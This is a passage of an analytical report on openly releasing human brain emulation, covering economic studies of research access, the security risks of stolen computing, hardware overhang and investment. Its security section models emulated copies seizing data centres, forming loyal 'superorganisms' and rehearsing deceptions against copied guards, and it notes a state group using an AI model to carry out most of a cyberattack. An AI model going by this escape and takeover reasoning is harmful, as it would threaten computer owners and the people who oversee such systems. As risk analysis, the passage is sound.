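Economists have found such comparisons elsewhere in biology. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled two important technologies for engineering mice: Cre-lox, which lets a researcher switch off a gene in chosen tissues, and the OncoMouse, which readily develops cancer. DuPont restricted the sharing of mice between laboratories and claimed rights over products that came from the research. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH negotiated agreements that let academics use both technologies for non-commercial work on much easier terms.

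In *Of Mice and Academics*, Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2016) counted the later papers that cited the articles first describing particular mice. They compared the change in citations for mice covered by the agreements with the change for mice made in other ways. Follow-on work on the covered mice increased and spread into a wider range of topics. Much of the increase came from researchers and institutions that had not worked with those mice before. The team also looked for the fall in the creation of new engineered mice that defenders of strong patents would expect, and did not find it.

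In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern (2011) studied a different kind of access, through biological resource centres. These centres store cell lines and microbes, check that they are correctly labelled, and send them to anyone who pays a modest fee. Scientists tend to deposit their best material, so a simple comparison would overstate a centre's effect. Furman and Stern therefore looked at whole collections that moved to a centre for reasons unrelated to their quality, such as a host laboratory losing its funding. They matched the articles that had introduced these materials with similar articles whose materials had not moved. After the move, citations rose by between about 50% and more than 100%, depending on the estimate. The study mainly covers the amount of follow-on work rather than its variety. The centre's checks probably account for part of the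 effect, since researchers who borrow cells from a stranger can't be sure what they are.

The gene studies draw on the race to sequence the human genome. Celera, a private company, published a draft in 2001 and protected its data by contract. Academics could use the sequences for non-commercial research but not redistribute them, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on them needed a licence. Celera's restrictions on each gene ended when the public Human Genome Project sequenced it, and by 2003 the project had sequenced them all.

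Heidi Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, examined 1,682 genes whose sequences only Celera held in 2001. By 2009, about 3% of them were used in a diagnostic test, compared with about 5% of the genes that the public project had sequenced in 2001. The public project may have sequenced the more promising genes first. One way she addressed this was to follow the same genes over time, and she found that research on a gene increased once its sequence became public. She estimated that Celera's intellectual property protection had reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%, even though it lasted two years at most.

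Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) got a different answer for patents. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* they found that patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before anyone patented them, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. Instead, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used differences in how lenient patent examiners are, which make the outcome partly a matter of luck. By both methods, patents had no important average effect on scientific papers, clinical trials or diagnostic tests. Like the Celera study, this one measured how much work followed, not whether it came from new people or covered new topics.

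Restricting access had large effects in these cases when the owner could keep the material from people, and little effect when the owner had only a legal claim against those who already had it. A patent has to describe the invention publicly, and most patented gene sequences were also in free databases, so scientists could ignore the patents and carry on working, and most did. John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed academic biomedical researchers for *View from the Bench* (2005) and found that only about 5% regularly checked for patents relevant to their work, whereas roughly a fifth of requests for another laboratory's materials failed. Celera and DuPont had more control because researchers needed something the company held, or had agreed to its terms to get it.

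The studies share a weakness, which is that some of the research they count as gained or lost may only have shifted between subjects. A scientist who takes up a newly available mouse may have dropped another one, and a company put off by Celera's terms may have developed a test for a different gene. A 30% drop in research on some genes therefore doesn't mean that research overall fell by 30%. The shift can still matter if it lets people work on the gene or mouse they think most promising, but the total gain from openness is probably smaller than the headline numbers.

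### What carries over to a human emulation

The difference between keeping a thing to oneself and patenting it should apply directly to emulation. If the first team published its translation method and also patented it, university laboratories would probably use it anyway, though a company planning to sell emulations would have to be more careful. If the team kept the method to itself, outsiders would lose about as much research with or without a patent. Even a short delay could have lasting effects. Celera's protection ended by 2003, but Williams could still detect the gap in 2009, presumably because people had started other projects and did not come back.

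The mouse agreements are limited evidence for open release, because companies still had to pay for licences and DuPont kept its patents. In this report's terms they were a generous form of gated access, yet they brought in new researchers and new topics. Celera also offered academics free use on conditions, with much worse results, so the conditions matter a great deal. A team might get most of the scientific benefit without letting everyone download everything, provided that approval was quick and researchers could share the material with colleagues and build products from it.

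Publishing a human emulation would not at first set off a craze like the one in September. Smith's Minecraft fly runs in real time on a computer with eight processor cores, which many hobbyists own. Schons estimates that a human model would need 20,000 GPUs. Amateurs could use AI tools to write the code, but they would still lack the hardware, so the early users would be governments, large companies and a few well-funded laboratories.

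That protection would be temporary. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the computing power of 20,000 GPUs would cost as much in about 23 years as eight GPUs do now. A file published on the first day would still be in circulation, so hobbyists could use it with whatever tools they had by then, and the team could no longer change the terms. The team also shouldn't expect anything like the male fly's eleven quiet months, because a human emulation would be front-page news on the day of its release.

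A mind file would also do more than a connectome does, even if the person running it were careless. Because the hobbyists invented the fly's inputs and outputs, much of its behaviour came from them rather than from the fly. A working human emulation would already understand speech and recognise a threat, so someone could frighten it without knowing anything about dopamine neurons. Unlike the fly model, it might well be able to suffer.

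None of the economic studies could have detected harm of this kind, because they count papers, diagnostic tests, clinical trials and new strains of mice. Those are reasonable measures of success when the material is a cell line or a gene sequence. By the same measures, a laboratory that ran ten thousand unwilling copies of a person and published the results would also count as successful.

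## The security argument: openness is safer only if computers can be defended

A mind file does nothing until somebody runs it, so the harm a group could do with a published emulation depends on how many computers the group controls. Most groups would have to buy or rent computers, but a thief could hijack other people's. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argued that open release would probably make emulation safer if owners can prevent this kind of theft, and might make it more dangerous if they can't. Peter Eckersley worked on computer security at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Anders Sandberg had co-written the 2008 emulation study with Nick Bostrom. Their paper went online in April 2014 but is often dated 2013 because it appeared in *Brain Emulation and Connectomics*, a special issue of the *Journal of Artificial General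 Intelligence* dated December 2013.

### From stolen processors to open software

The argument begins with what Eckersley and Sandberg call economic property rights in CPU cycles, the ticks of a processor's clock. Economists use "economic property rights" for what an owner can control in practice, whatever the law says, so here the phrase means practical control over a computer's work. If thieves take every car parked on a street, the owners still have legal title to their cars but very little economic right to them. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be comparatively safe if computer owners can enforce such rights, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if cycles are easy to steal.

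They then apply the same condition to publication. Open technology looks safer to them if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but it may be more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". They cite some arguments that computers can be secured, so they tentatively favour developing emulation through open scientific methods and free software. A team could follow that recommendation and still keep every mind file private, so it falls short of full release.

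Stealing computing power would matter more once emulations exist, because a stolen computer could then do a skilled person's job. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) explained that making another copy is profitable as long as renting a computer costs less than an emulation can earn. Competition between copies pushes wages down and the price of computing up until honest owners barely break even. A thief pays no rent, so stealing computers would still be profitable.

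Shulman also thought that copies could cooperate unusually well. Copies made from one saved file start with the same loyalties. If they are willing to be deleted and replaced before their views drift apart, they can pursue a shared aim without contracts or courts. He called such a group a superorganism. A criminal gang with one loyal emulated member and a stolen data centre could copy that member instead of recruiting strangers who might go to the police.

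His military example suggests why governments might worry. In it, either of two powers could destroy the other by striking first, but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants in the retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism could regard it as normal turnover, since it could replace the lost members from saved files once it had built new hardware.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that copies would bind themselves together so tightly. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he replied that shared values might reduce theft between copies of one person, but that emulations would still need enforced property rights to protect them from copies of other people, who might rob or enslave them. On this view, a society of emulations depends on secure ownership of computers even if superorganisms never form.

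### One stolen data centre

Suppose a group breaks into a data centre with 200,000 GPUs and tries to fill it with copies of one of its members. At Schons's figure of roughly 20,000 GPUs for one human model, it could run ten. Ten extra people are not much of a threat unless they can use the first data centre to capture others. What matters is then

spread = data centres captured per day from each one held × days the group keeps each one

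In an invented example, the group captures a new centre every 40 days from each one it holds, and owners recover a centre after 10 days. The spread is then 0.25, so four thefts lead on average to one more, and the outbreak dies out after about 1.3 centres in total. If each capture takes only five days, the spread is 2 and the number of thefts doubles each round. After ten rounds, the group would be taking about a thousand centres per round, if that many existed. Eckersley and Sandberg's favourable case can hold even if computers can be broken into, but owners have to keep the spread well below one. They can do so by recovering centres quickly as well as by keeping thieves out.

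If owners can defend their computers and the technology is open, a group that hijacks 200,000 processors to run ten copies of an emulation gains little. The operator notices the unfamiliar work and cuts the power, which stops the copies. The group still has its emulation, but banks, hospitals and police forces can run emulations too, on far more hardware, and some of them will have copies checking their own systems. A rich group could rent computers instead of stealing time on them, so rental companies would need to know their customers.

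With the same secure computers and closed technology, the group would have no emulation to put in the data centre, which looks safer still. One possible reason to prefer openness is that the most dangerous user might be the emulation's owner, who can fill its own data centres without stealing anything. If the technology were closed, outsiders would have no comparable workforce, no way to examine the copies' loyalties, and no practice in defending themselves against emulated attackers. This argument for openness is weaker if many of the outsiders who would gain an emulation are hostile.

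Insecure computers and open technology are the worst combination for theft. The ten copies can spend all day looking for the next data centre, and each capture adds ten more attackers, so the rate of capture rises. Any other group with the same download can do this too. Owners can run emulations to defend their computers, but they may lose the computers those emulations run on. A government that couldn't tell whose copies were running where might cut off power to data centres on its own territory and attack those abroad.

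If computers are insecure and the technology is closed, the group has to steal an emulation as well as the computers to run it on. But a group able to steal one could probably steal the other, so secrecy may not offer much protection. The US National Security Agency kept a tool for breaking into Windows computers secret for years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained it and published it in April 2017. A month later, a malicious program called WannaCry used the tool to infect more than 200,000 computers, and disrupted British hospitals. If an intelligence agency can't protect a small program, a start-up might not be able to protect an emulation, although the larger file would take longer to steal.

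Secrecy would still have some value despite this objection. At first only a few organisations, mostly intelligence agencies, might be able to steal a closed emulation, while anybody could download an open one. The secret tool was also useful to its owner for years before others obtained it. Secrecy would probably delay misuse and reduce the number of groups capable of it, though it would do least against hostile states.

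How much a release helps thieves also depends on what it contains. A group that downloads a stranger's mind file gets a worker, but that worker may not want to help steal data centres. The group would have to persuade or deceive the emulated person, and could restart the file after each failed attempt. To copy its own members, the group would need the translation method and a way to scan them. An open simulator would help thieves much less than a mind file or the translation method.

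Emulation may also add less to the danger now that a thief can fill a stolen data centre with AI systems that anyone can download. Emulations would make the theft more dangerous only if they could do something those systems couldn't, or if the thief trusted them more. Shulman's point about loyalty may therefore be stronger than his point about cheap labour.

### Attack and defence in 2025 and 2026

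AI has made flaws in software much easier to find. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The seven finalists found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 a task. The rules required the teams to publish their systems.

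In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic first gave the model to a limited group of companies and software maintainers so they could repair their products. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired at the time of the announcement.

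Attackers have similar tools. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used an earlier Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, and the group broke into a few of them.

The closest precedent for the stolen data centre is a less sophisticated attack. Also in November 2025, the security company Oligo described attackers who had taken over clusters of computers running Ray, a free program that spreads AI work across many machines, and used their GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. The weakness had been public for two years, and Ray's developers had warned users not to leave the program reachable from the internet. Attackers do take over the kind of hardware that an emulation would need, though in this case its owners had left it exposed.

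Defenders also have a method that could eventually rule out whole classes of flaws. In machine-checked software, a programmer writes down what the program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code does it. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers in Australia proved correct in 2009. DARPA later put it on an unmanned helicopter and gave professional hackers control of one part of the software, but they couldn't reach the rest.

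The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code, and a data centre runs many millions of lines. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics, so verifying software should take much less work. Emulation software might also be easier to verify than most, because a simulator repeats the same equations at every step and could run on a machine with very little other software. Proving one such machine secure would be much easier than proving a general-purpose data centre secure, though thieves could still use a data centre that has not been proven secure.

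A proof about software usually assumes that the hardware works as described, and Eckersley did not trust the hardware. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), he thought that truly secure systems would require rebuilding hardware from the ground up. Most devices leak information about their secrets through the time they take to run a program, the power they use or the radio signals they emit. Computers also contain smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s, which nobody had rigorously re-engineered to resist modern attacks. He expected AI developers to care more about being first than about fixing these problems.

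These remarks fit poorly with the paper, which leans towards the view that computers can be defended, but they don't contradict it, because computers might be defensible in principle and still need decades of work. Later events mostly supported his worry. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that came from design choices made for speed and let programs on most modern processors read data they should not see. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secrets from the protected areas of the newest Intel and AMD server chips. That attack wouldn't help a distant thief, but it would help a dishonest operator running someone else's emulation.

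### Who looks, and who installs the repair

Anyone can look for mistakes in open software, including people with no connection to the project. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a test machine was taking about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems include, and found that a contributor had hidden a way in for attackers. Freund could investigate the code because it was open, but openness had also helped the contributor, who had spent more than two years doing useful volunteer work to gain the maintainer's trust.

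Finding a flaw protects nobody until the people running the software install the patch. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the WannaCry attack, which hit people who had not installed it. Publishing a patch can even help attackers by showing them where unpatched machines are vulnerable. For those machines, a public search for flaws may do more harm than good.

Emulations would add a reason to delay repairs. Repairing a simulator could mean pausing a person and restarting them on altered code. If the repair changed the timing or rounding of the calculations, the person might reasonably ask for evidence that it would not also change who they are. Hospitals already put off updating medical devices for fear of breaking them, and an emulation's owner would have even more reason to wait.

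Open release could also lead everyone to use the same simulator. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that a single heavily protected system can be very hard to break into, but one successful attack compromises every copy. He considered it an open question whether using a variety of systems is safer.

A widely used mind file would create another form of the same problem. Eckersley warned that AI security systems might be vulnerable to the tricks that work on human staff. If a thousand companies used copies of one trustworthy person as guards, a thief with the public file could rehearse a lie on a private copy until it worked, then try it on all thousand. A company could reduce the danger by training its copy privately or employing several different people, but either would cost more than using the free file unmodified.

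On this evidence, Eckersley and Sandberg's favourable case probably holds for large operators that install patches quickly. They can search their own code with AI before attackers see it, and they have staff to notice a break-in. The outlook looks much worse for owners who take months to install patches, because attackers can now find and use flaws faster. An emulation that needs 20,000 closely linked GPUs could run only at large sites, most of which have full-time security teams. In *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of emulations, Hanson says that their hardware would probably be specialised. If so, thieves might have to break into one of the few sites built to run emulations. Once a copy fits on a handful of ordinary GPUs, thieves could run it on neglected clusters like those in the Ray attacks.

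### What should come first

That change in hardware bears on the two claims Eckersley and Sandberg make about the order of research. The claim they consider weaker is that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because it would increase the initial population of emulations. They add that this prediction depends on the scenario.

A larger first population could help if it contained many different people. Suppose laboratories had scanned 10,000 volunteers before anyone had a method for translating a scan into a working model. Once the method arrived, all 10,000 could start at about the same time, and no single person's loyalties would dominate. If the method came first, the first volunteer might be copied a million times before the second had been scanned. A varied population would also make it harder for thieves to rehearse one lie and use it everywhere.

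*Replication Ethics* (2017) points out that emulating a brain relies on knowing which of its features matter to its function. Someone who scans a brain before knowing this may leave out something essential, as today's electron microscope images leave out most of the chemistry. Slicing destroys the tissue, so it could not be scanned again. Raw human scans are also so large that laboratories would probably keep only the traced maps, and they would have to decide what to trace before knowing what mattered.

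Scanning brains early could also shorten the warning before emulation arrives. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes his point that the amount of warning depends on the order in which scanning, hardware and modelling are developed. If only computing power is missing, anyone can see emulation coming by watching the price of computing fall. If the scans and computers are ready and only the method for turning scans into working models is missing, one laboratory's discovery could suddenly bring thousands of emulated people into existence, leaving security teams little time to prepare.

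Eckersley and Sandberg are more confident that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The stolen data centre, for example, holds ten copies with today's hardware. If the cost of computing halves every two years until 2048, about when Schons expects the first human emulation, a data centre that costs the same will hold about 20,000.

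The thieves could also run fewer, faster copies, since Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed. The same hardware could run 200 copies at a hundred times human speed. If the owner took ten days to recover the centre, each copy would have had nearly three years to plan its next move. In 2026, each of the ten copies would have had ten days at most.

However, arriving sooner would leave less time to make computers secure. If Eckersley was right that engineers must rebuild the hardware, an early emulation would run on machines from before they had done so. The benefit of slower processors probably outweighs this at first, since few places could run even one copy and their owners could guard them closely. But on Schons's forecast, that period will be over before emulation works. By 2048, enough computing power to emulate one person would cost about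 as much as ten GPUs do today, and thieves already take over clusters worth more than that. A team that succeeded then would need ordinary owners to be able to defend their computers, which many can't do now, because guarding a few data centres would not be enough to contain what it published.

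## How release would change the speed of progress

If teams share data while they are still working, the first emulation may arrive sooner. Publishing after success doesn't change that date but shortens the wait for everyone else. A rule forcing successful teams to publish could slow the work, because it might deter some funders. The size of these effects depends largely on how many emulations the world's computers could run when the first one works.

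### Sharing before anyone has succeeded

Sharing data should help a lot at this stage because modellers have so little. Recordings and wiring from the same animal are very rare. Even for the worm, which has about 300 neurons, Zanichelli and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that a highly predictive model would need almost ten times as many recordings as now exist. Laboratories could reach that total much sooner by pooling their recordings.

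Sharing also improves the tracing software. When a proofreader corrects a traced neuron, the correction becomes a training example, and the software then makes fewer mistakes on the next brain. If ten laboratories keep their corrections to themselves, each trains its software on only a tenth of the examples.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, argues that early work is unlikely to save much time. It assumes that AI will eventually be able to do nearly all the thinking in neuroscience, and will redo most of what people have worked out by then. By its admittedly rough estimate, if such AI is ten years away, everything the field achieves in the meantime will shorten the eventual project by about two months. This estimate seems too low for data. AI could rewrite a simulator quickly, but it can't make mice mature faster, so shared recordings should keep their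 value longer than shared code.

### The second team's bill

Once one team has succeeded, how much other teams save depends on which parts they can download. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats the translation method as closer to a one-time cost for the whole field, because people differ more in their wiring than in the rules their neurons follow. Learning those rules by experiment might cost $100 million if a million measurements are enough, or $5–10 billion if it takes a hundred million. Each new scan would cost about $4 billion, using a technique that swells brain tissue until its synapses are visible under a light microscope. Publishing the method would therefore save a second team about 2% of its total cost at the low estimate and more than half at the high one.

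Release could also save a second team from scanning a brain and then finding that it had failed to record an important molecule. A reliable list of what to record might be worth billions of dollars to that team, even if the rest of the method stayed private.

A mind file would save the whole bill for anyone content to run the same person.

### How far computers might be ahead

A hardware overhang is the computing power available when emulation first works, beyond what one emulation needs. Sandberg (2014) estimated how large it might be in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. A Monte Carlo model repeatedly draws its uncertain inputs at random and calculates the result each time, to show how the results are distributed.

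Each of Sandberg's runs first draws the level of biological detail that an emulation needs, which sets the computing power required. It then draws a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for the future price of computing that follows past data and eventually levels off. Together these give the year in which the project can afford a big enough computer. Serious work on scanning and interpreting whole brains starts at a random point in the 30 years after 2014. Scanning succeeds roughly ten years after that, give or take ten, while the time that neuroscience needs has a spread of 30 years. Finally,

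arrival = the latest of the hardware, scanning and neuroscience dates

Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times. In a fifth of the runs, computers never became good enough. In the rest, the median arrival year was 2064, with a quarter of arrivals before 2053 and a quarter after 2080. Schons's forecast of the late 2040s is earlier than at least three quarters of Sandberg's successful runs.

The table shows how often each requirement was the last to be met, using two sets of historical data on computing, and how many emulations a million dollars would then buy on the first day.

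| Last to arrive | Share of runs, 2006 data | Share of runs, 2001 data | Emulations per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 56% | 32% | 0.001 to 1 |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | commonly under 1,000, sometimes billions |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | commonly under 1,000, sometimes billions |

The hardware row follows from how the model works. If hardware arrives last, the project succeeds in the first year that its whole budget buys one emulation. A million dollars would then buy one emulation if the budget is $1 million, or a thousandth of one if the budget is $1 billion, so nobody could suddenly run many copies. Electricity might also be an obstacle, because in some runs the earliest emulation would use more power than the whole world generated when Sandberg wrote.

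If the neuroscience is ready last, computers may by then have been powerful enough for decades, and a million dollars would buy many emulations at once or a few very fast ones. The same is true if scanning is last, although Sandberg expects the copies might then come from only a few scanned brains. In the most extreme tenth of runs, a million dollars bought 10^16 emulations, over a million for every person alive. In these runs the brain turns out to be simple and the breakthrough comes late, and Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them.

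He also warned that the model mostly combines "the author's own guesses". With the 2001 data, the last requirement met is usually neuroscience rather than hardware. If computing power instead grows at its long-run historical rate without levelling off, the median arrival date moves to 2115 and hardware is usually last. The 56% figure is therefore weak evidence about which requirement will come last, and the model is more useful for showing how much the order matters.

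More recent evidence suggests that neuroscience will be the last step. In the summary of their 2025 survey, Zanichelli and colleagues name experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Sandberg has called their report the most useful quantitative update he has seen on the subject. Anton Arkhipov helped simulate a whole cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. In Dueweke's article for the Allen Institute, he takes the result as a sign that much larger models are achievable with enough computing power. Carboncopies thinks mapping has advanced so quickly that it is no longer the field's main challenge, though recording from living brains is still hard.

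The overhang is still small, though. At a rough price of $30,000 per GPU, the 20,000 GPUs that Schons estimates for one human model would cost $600 million. A million dollars would then buy one six-hundredth of an emulation, which is near the bottom of Sandberg's range for hardware arriving last. If the price of computing halves every two years until 2048, a million dollars will buy about three emulations, and $600 million will buy about 2,000. So data may already be the bottleneck, but a large overhang would build up only while neuroscientists finished their work.

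### The same release with room for ten copies or ten thousand

Suppose the first team publishes everything, including the mind file of a brain scientist who wants to help with the research, and computer owners are willing to provide enough capacity to run ten copies. By the estimates in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, half a percent of the world's AI computing could run about that many at the end of 2026.

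Ten copies working as researchers would hardly change the pace of the field. Fewer than 500 people work on emulation now, so the copies would add about 2% to the workforce. If capacity doubled every two years, there would be 28 copies after three years. By then the copies would have done about 53 years of work, against 1,500 by the 500 humans. However, a rival that would have taken three years to build its own emulation could start examining this one immediately, which would help its research.

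With capacity for 10,000 copies, the same release would add about 53,000 years of work in three years, or 35 times as much as the humans did. The copies could start work as soon as people had downloaded the file, perhaps within weeks, so legislators and engineers would have almost no time to prepare. If there were capacity for only ten copies at release, they would have 20 years to prepare while capacity grew to 10,000 at the same rate of doubling.

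By 2046, half a percent of the world's AI computing capacity would be enough to run about 10,000 copies, again assuming that capacity doubles every two years. The large case is therefore close to what Schons's forecast implies, and the small case is close to what would happen if someone succeeded tomorrow.

A first team that kept its work secret could still fill the 10,000 places itself if it had enough money to rent the computers. In that case, release would speed up research only to the extent that other people had computers the team couldn't rent, or better ideas about what the copies should work on.

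### Hanson's argument against delay

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that delaying emulation would make its arrival more sudden. He expected some governments to ban it for fear that cheap copies would lower wages. Computers would keep improving in the meantime, so when a country did allow emulation, even the first copies would be cheap and fast. The delay would also increase inequality, because copies of the first few people scanned could fill most jobs before anyone else had the chance. He concluded that technologists should help speed up the work.

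The argument requires something else to keep improving while emulation is held back. Hanson pointed out that delaying nanotechnology, the construction of objects atom by atom, might have the opposite effect, because ordinary factories would improve in the meantime and nanotechnology would be a smaller advance over them.

Whether he is right about emulation depends on which requirement is met last. Suppose one project can afford enough computing to run one emulation by 2040, but nobody finds the translation method until 2050. If computing prices halve every two years, the same budget will run 32 copies in 2050. If shared data brought the method forward to 2044, the budget would run four. In this example, finding the method earlier makes the arrival of emulations more gradual, as Hanson expected and Eckersley and Sandberg also argued.

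Now suppose the method is ready in 2040 but the hardware isn't ready until 2050. Finding the method in 2034, or delaying it until 2045 by banning brain research, would change neither the date of the first emulation nor the overhang. Hanson's argument applies only if the ban delays the method beyond 2050.

Some kinds of early sharing therefore reduce the overhang, while others increase it. If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, publishing recordings brings the first emulation closer and leaves less time for spare computing power to build up. A faster simulator could instead increase the overhang. If it needed half as much computing, it would double the number of copies that could run on the first day, as two more years of falling prices would, and might not bring that day any closer. If hardware is the last requirement, the same simulator would bring emulation forward without creating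 much of an overhang. On present evidence, the case for sharing data is stronger than the case for sharing better simulators or chip designs, except where researchers need the faster simulator to test their models.

The overhang may also grow more slowly than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator in 2004 with El Capitan, an American supercomputer of the 2020s. Processing power rose about 42,400-fold between them, but memory rose only 540-fold. At those rates, ten years of delay would increase processing power about 200-fold and memory about 23-fold. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* finds that memory determines how many GPUs an emulation needs, so memory growth is the better guide to the overhang. A 23-fold increase is still large enough for Hanson's argument to matter.

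A more serious problem is that Hanson assumed emulation would come before human-level AI, which now looks unlikely. If AI comes first, most of the world's computers would already be running it when a breakthrough in neuroscience made emulation possible. Their owners would switch only if emulation paid better, so most computers would keep running AI unless emulations became far cheaper to run. Governments might still pay to move some computers to emulation, but the sudden increase in workers would be much smaller than Hanson expected.

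### What forced release would do to investment

A legal duty to publish could cause a delay of the kind Hanson warned about. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), Shulman argued that a company with the first cost-effective emulation would do best to keep it private for a time and improve it, since selling the technology would let competitors enter the market. Compulsory release would remove that private period and let competitors enter immediately.

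The earlier invented example shows when this would matter. Development cost $20 billion, and a million copies earned their owner $80 billion a year. An investor who gave the project a one-in-ten chance would want success to be worth at least $200 billion, or two and a half years of exclusive sales. Compulsory release would eliminate those sales. But if there were room for only 10,000 copies, exclusive sales would bring in $800 million a year. The investor would then need 250 years of them, and would stay out with or without the rule.

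The rule would therefore deter private investors mainly when they expected a large overhang. If their withdrawal slowed neuroscience while computers kept improving, the overhang would grow further. Public funders could replace this money for small animals, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating an insect-sized brain would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Replacing it for a human emulation would be much harder. The study of engineered mice found that the creation of new strains did not fall after access became easier, but a mouse strain costs far less to create than the $20 billion a human emulation might cost.

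Funding would probably be easier to find after the first success. In the same 2008 debate, James Miller imagined a first emulation that ran at a tenth of human speed on rented hardware worth billions of dollars. It would be useless as a worker, but everyone would expect its cost to keep falling, and he thought governments would spend trillions in response. If so, compulsory release would do most of its damage before the first success.

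### When emulations do the research

Emulated scientists could work on making emulation cheaper, which would make room for more emulated scientists. Shulman pointed out that this feedback is stronger when there are more computers to run them on, because

emulated researchers = computing power available ÷ computing power each one needs

A discovery that halves the computing power needed to run each emulation doubles the number of emulated researchers, adding ten if there were ten before and 10,000 if there were 10,000. He thought that with few computers the field might run out of easy improvements before this feedback had much effect, but that with many computers it could cause an explosive rise in ability.

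Whether research speeds up also depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Suppose 10,000 emulated researchers need a year to halve the computing power that each of them uses. The same computers can then run 20,000. If the next halving takes one and a half times as much work, they finish it in nine months, and progress accelerates. If it takes twice as much work, they need another year. If it takes three times as much, they need 18 months, and progress slows even though the workforce has doubled.

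Hanson objected in the debate that being good at making emulations doesn't make a company good at making cheaper ones. He argued that its emulated researchers aren't free, because it could rent them out instead, and that anyone else with money can pay for research too. Shulman replied that, at first, only this company could spend its money on emulated researchers, so it would get far more research for each dollar. Release would remove that advantage and spread the feedback across the field. But the field would move faster only if the people using the file shared their improvements, which an ordinary open licence might not require.

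Some improvements could come quickly because they need little laboratory work. For example, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests deleting the weakest 50 to 90% of an emulation's synapses, which might cut its memory needs by a factor of two to ten. Nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. Emulated researchers could run the trimmed and full versions side by side and compare them. But checking whether the trimmed version is still the same person after a year means simulating a year of that person's life. Current hardware could run an emulation at no more than about five times human speed, so the test would take at least ten weeks.

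That speed limit exists because all 20,000 GPUs have to finish each step, which covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, before any of them can start the next. At ten times human speed, they would have 10 microseconds for each step, but the calculations for the neurons alone take about 11. The 20,000 GPUs needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. So if AI systems can do this research, the feedback will start before the first emulation exists, and emulated scientists will add little to it.

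Emulating more people would still require laboratory work, and ten thousand emulated scientists would have to wait for it just as human scientists do. Cultured neurons take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and preparing a human brain for imaging takes several weeks. The memo estimates that even superintelligent AI would need at least six months to produce a first human emulation, and probably over a year.

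They would also have to get the equipment built. Scanning one human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes, and manufacturers now make a few hundred of these and similar instruments a year. Published designs would let more factories make them, but the factories would still have to find enough lasers, lenses and cameras.

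## Who would gain: wide access and the first team's lead

While suitable microscopes are scarce, somebody has to decide whose brains to scan first. Hanson argued in 1994 that if scanning a person costs far more than copying an emulation, billions of copies of the first few dozen people scanned could fill almost every job. Supporters of wide release hope to prevent that, but release could also make it worse, depending on what the team publishes. Release would also shorten the first team's lead, which a careful team could have used to work on safety.

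### Whose copies would get the jobs

Hanson's example is an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having copies of herself. Each copy needs a computer to run on, and an investor will lend the copy money for one if its wages can cover the repayments. She agrees to more copies as long as each would find its life worth living on what is left of its wages after repayments. Contract lawyers' wages then fall towards the lowest that any such lawyer will accept. Many of the previous lawyers lose their jobs, but the total number of contract lawyers rises. A large share of them are now copies of one person.

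People scanned later would struggle to catch up, because the early emulations would already have more experience and lower costs, and employers would know what they could do. Hanson did see some limits to this advantage. Copies of one person think alike, which is a drawback in creative work, and people learn most jobs partly by watching colleagues, which takes time.

Publishing a mind file would strengthen the early advantage. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a copy costs $20,000 a year to run and does work worth $100,000, and that a new scan costs $4 billion, as *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates. While the first owner charges $100,000, a rival who scans someone equally good can charge slightly less and earn nearly $80,000 a year from each copy. The rival recovers the cost of the scan after about 50,000 copy-years.

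Once the first file is free, employers pay only the running cost, so a second person is worth scanning only if they are better at the job. If they are 10% better, employers will pay at most an extra $10,000 a year, and recovering the cost takes

$4 billion ÷ $10,000 = 400,000 copy-years

That is eight times as many as before. An occupation with millions of workers could justify it, but employers in much smaller ones would probably keep using the free file.

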